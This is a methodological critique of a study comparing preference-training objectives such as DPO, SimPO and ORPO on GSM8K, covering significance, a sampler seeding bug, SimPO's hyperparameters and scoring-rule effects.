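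The table doesn't support the figure of 1 point either. The median distance from DPO, in either direction, is 2.4 points, and the best objective scores 12 points above the worst even with SimPO excluded. Li writes that "the upside is noise, the downside is real". But AlphaPO's 8-point deficit has a larger p-value than the leads of ORPO and DPOP, so anyone who dismisses those leads as noise should dismiss the deficit too.

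Luck probably accounts for some of ORPO's lead, since it is the best of 19. If all the objectives were equally good, the best would still beat DPO by about 1.9 points on average. The natural next step is to retrain only ORPO and DPO with new seeds, which would need no correction for multiple comparisons. If ORPO's true lead is 2 points, about 13 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Li's runs at this size took 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU, so the 26 runs would take 6 to 12 GPU-hours.

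Li looked for patterns among families of objectives and found none. For example, the family without a reference model includes both ORPO, which ranked first, and SimPO, which ranked last. Grouping objectives by whether they directly support the chosen answer's probability looks more promising. ORPO and CPO each include a supervised term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen answer, and DPOP, according to oxRL's documentation, prevents that answer's probability from falling. All three scored above DPO. Plain supervised fine-tuning scored higher still, at 54.4%, in a separate set of runs. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, suspected that the supervised term explained ORPO's GSM8K results in their own experiments, where ORPO scored 42.2% and DPO 21.8% with one of the base models. This grouping comes from looking at the finished table, so it needs a separate test, such as comparing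 DPO with and without the supervised term.

### A seed that changed nothing

When several processors share a training run, code called a sampler shuffles the examples and gives each processor its part. All the processors have to use the same shuffled order, or some examples would go to two of them and others to none. Li's framework used PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which takes the seed for the shuffle as an optional argument. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*, the seed defaults to 0 and should be the same on every processor.

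Li's framework never passed its training seed to the sampler, so every supervised or preference-training run saw the data in the same order. These runs start from an already trained language model and have no new scoring head to initialise, so almost nothing else was random. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. The standard deviation across those runs would be zero, and a reader unaware of the bug could conclude that the method is very stable.

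Li found the fault, explained it and retrained five methods at this size with working seeds. DPO's results now exist in three versions:

| DPO at 1.5 billion parameters | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the repair | 3, identical | 51.18 | 0 |
| After the repair | 3 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
| Comparison of twenty objectives | 5 | 49.76 | 2.27 |

(Li gives 0.61 for the second row because of dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$.) The repair lowered DPO's score by 2.1 points, twice the effect Li attributes to the choice of loss, and SimPO's by 4.8 points. Li replies that the core findings hold, and the order of the five methods did stay the same. But the repaired runs put IPO 3.2 points ahead of DPO, close to its lead of 2.6 in the larger comparison. This is some evidence that switching from DPO's loss to IPO's helps.

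It's less clear what the five seeds measure in the comparison of twenty objectives. Li reports that 12 of the objectives ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, and attributes this to the sampler. But every objective's accuracy varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Li used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so if the final weights were identical, the accuracies should have been nearly identical.

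Perhaps the losses come from runs before the repair and the accuracies from runs after it. Otherwise, the variation must have arisen during evaluation, and the five results for each of those 12 objectives are five measurements of one trained model. In that case, the standard deviations would not measure variation between training runs, and if DPO is among the 12, all 19 comparisons would depend on a single trained DPO model. Comparing the saved weights of two seeds would show which explanation is correct. A team can catch such a fault earlier by checking that the first batch changes with the seed.

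Li also repeated some runs at 3 billion parameters. DPO scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and Li suggests that training may become less stable with scale. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the standard deviation of those two scores is 2.8 points, only slightly more than the 2.27 in the five-run result at 1.5 billion. SimPO's 3-billion score after the repair, 6.90%, is the same as before to two decimals. It may be the old run, in which case it can't confirm Li's claim that SimPO does badly "regardless of seed".

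### SimPO's settings

The one significant result in the comparison depends on SimPO's hyperparameters. SimPO drops DPO's reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta-\gamma), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $|y|$ an answer's length in tokens. The constant $\gamma$ is a target for the reward margin $\beta\Delta$, much like the $m$ in Llama 2.

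Li used $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. Meng and colleagues, who call tuning crucial, searched $\beta$ values of 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ values from 0.3 to 1.6. The policy reaches the target when $\Delta=\gamma/\beta$. This ratio is between 0.12 and 0.8 in Meng and colleagues' final settings, and they later advised users to try 0.25 to 0.4. In Li's settings the ratio is 5, so to reach the target, the chosen answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable, on a geometric average, as those of the rejected answer.

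The slope of the loss shows what this does to training. For a pair with difference $\Delta$, its size is $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$. Relative to its value at $\Delta=0$, it changes as follows:

| Settings | $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=1$ | $\Delta=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | 100% | 37% | 6% |
| $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ | 100% | 96% | 92% |

With the usual settings, a pair soon stops influencing the policy once the policy separates the two answers, but with Li's settings, training keeps pushing them apart almost as hard as at the start. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves, and Li made three passes through the data in batches of 8, whereas Meng and colleagues made one pass in batches of 128. This could well have damaged the policy, though only a run with the usual settings would show how much.

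Li writes that each of the twenty objectives used its published default hyperparameters. The values for SimPO don't come from the paper that introduced it, but they match the defaults in the documentation for Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, a class that offers SimPO as an option and uses the same default $\beta$ for several losses. Its default learning rate and number of passes also match Li's. Li does not name it as the source, so this may be a coincidence. Swift instead defaults to $\beta=2.0$ and $\gamma=1.0$ for SimPO, and PyTorch's version also uses $\beta=2.0$. Using the defaults could therefore give very different results depending on the library.

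Li defends the lack of tuning by arguing that defaults reflect what practitioners do and that tuning twenty objectives would multiply the number of runs. Li adds that tuning might recover part of the gap but is unlikely to change the conclusion, since no objective won significantly even though the top-ranked one's effect size exceeded 2 standard deviations. But an effect that large is a reason to suspect a real advantage that five runs couldn't confirm.

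Cost is a fair concern in general, but less so here. Testing nine settings for each of the twenty objectives would take 180 runs. Li's 100 runs took 30 GPU-hours, so training 180 would take about 54 GPU-hours, or roughly $160 at Li's price of $3 an hour, plus the cost of evaluation. Other objectives may have needed tuning too. Li reports that the training loss diverged for SPPO and CalDPO, yet they finished third and fifth. AlphaPO, which generalises SimPO, came second to last.

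### SimPO's own ablations

Meng and colleagues tested the two new parts of SimPO, length normalisation and the target margin, by removing each in turn. They used two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. "Base" is the pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning on public data, and "Instruct" is Mistral's own finished assistant. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

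| Variant | Base | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| Without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| Without the target margin ($\gamma=0$) | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| DPO, for comparison | 15.1 | 26.8 |

Removing length normalisation did the most harm, and the policy trained without it wrote long, repetitive answers. On held-out data, the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation and 0.34 with it. These correlations support the explanation better than the win rates alone, because they show the bias that normalisation is meant to prevent.

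The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Without normalisation, the score difference for 200-token answers is 200 times as large at the same $\beta$, so the ablated version needs a much smaller $\beta$. Meng and colleagues searched $\beta$ values from 0.01 to 0.1 for CPO, which resembles SimPO without normalisation but adds a supervised term. CPO's win rate on Instruct was 23.8%, 4.7 points higher than the ablated SimPO's, though on Base it was only 9.8%. If the ablation kept SimPO's $\beta$, part of the drop on Instruct may have occurred because that $\beta$ was too large.

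Removing the target margin lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points on Base and 1.2 on Instruct. This doesn't establish that the margin matters more on Base, because the full system used $\gamma=1.6$ there and only 0.3 on Instruct, so setting $\gamma$ to zero was a far smaller change on Instruct. The 1.2-point drop could also easily be noise, as AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 questions. As $\gamma$ increased in a sweep, pairwise accuracy kept rising while the win rate rose and then fell, so a team that tuned $\gamma$ by accuracy would have chosen too large a value.

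### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li's most striking result is that SimPO, the worst of the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, becomes the best at 7 billion. Nine of the ten pairs of methods change order between the two sizes. Li attributes this to model scale.

The training method changed as well, however. Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7 billion, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. To separate the two causes, Li ran what the paper calls a 2×2 factorial:

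| | All weights | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | Yes | Yes |
| 7 billion parameters | **No** | Yes |

These cells can show whether LoRA changes the order at 3 billion parameters and whether the larger model changes it under LoRA. Without a 7-billion run that doesn't use LoRA, we can't tell whether the reversal would occur there or calculate the interaction between scale and LoRA. Such an interaction is quite plausible, because LoRA limits how the weights can change and so may protect a large model from a loss that keeps pushing the weights to change.

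Li acknowledges that the study covers only one model family. The repaired reruns covered only the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so the two seeds per method at 7 billion probably amount to one training run. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7 billion, which is too small a difference to trust from one run of each.

How the test reads the answers turns out to matter even more. Strict scoring accepts a final answer only in the required format, while flexible scoring extracts a number from the text more leniently. These are the accuracies under both rules, with the 1.5-billion results from before the repair:

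| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters and stays behind DPO, IPO and KTO at both sizes. Those three methods still overtake supervised fine-tuning, so part of the reversal remains, but SimPO no longer goes from worst to best. Li explains the reversal similarly, writing that the larger models differ mainly in how well they follow the format, but the study's summary presents it as an effect of scale.

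SimPO oddly scores *higher* under the stricter rule. Li takes this as a sign of excellent formatting. But if the flexible rule picks the last number in the text, it could also mean that the policy keeps writing after giving its answer. Reading a few dozen answers on which the two rules disagree would show which explanation is right.

Li ran half of the factorial on a 3-billion-parameter model, where format dominates the results. Before training, the model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. Whether training helped or did serious harm therefore depends on the scoring rule, and a test of LoRA under strict scoring may measure formatting more than mathematics.

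### The small differences on other tests

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best of the main methods, SGRPO (Li's version of GRPO), scores 19.3 points higher on GSM8K than the worst, SimPO. SimPO's settings account for an unknown part of that gap, and without SimPO the spread is 8.9 points. The spread is 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and 0.47 points on the average of three tests of general reasoning. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters only on the task used in training.

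Li also writes that the ranking inverts on MATH, where SimPO comes second. With 5,000 problems and accuracies near 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. That is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the MATH ranking is very weak evidence that any objective is better than another.

Training on school mathematics changed scores on the general tests by at most 0.3 points, so the methods had little room to differ. This result can't show that they would perform equally well after training on broader data. When Meng and colleagues trained the Base version of Mistral on general chat comparisons, its GSM8K scores ranged from 4.8% to 42.2%, depending on the objective.
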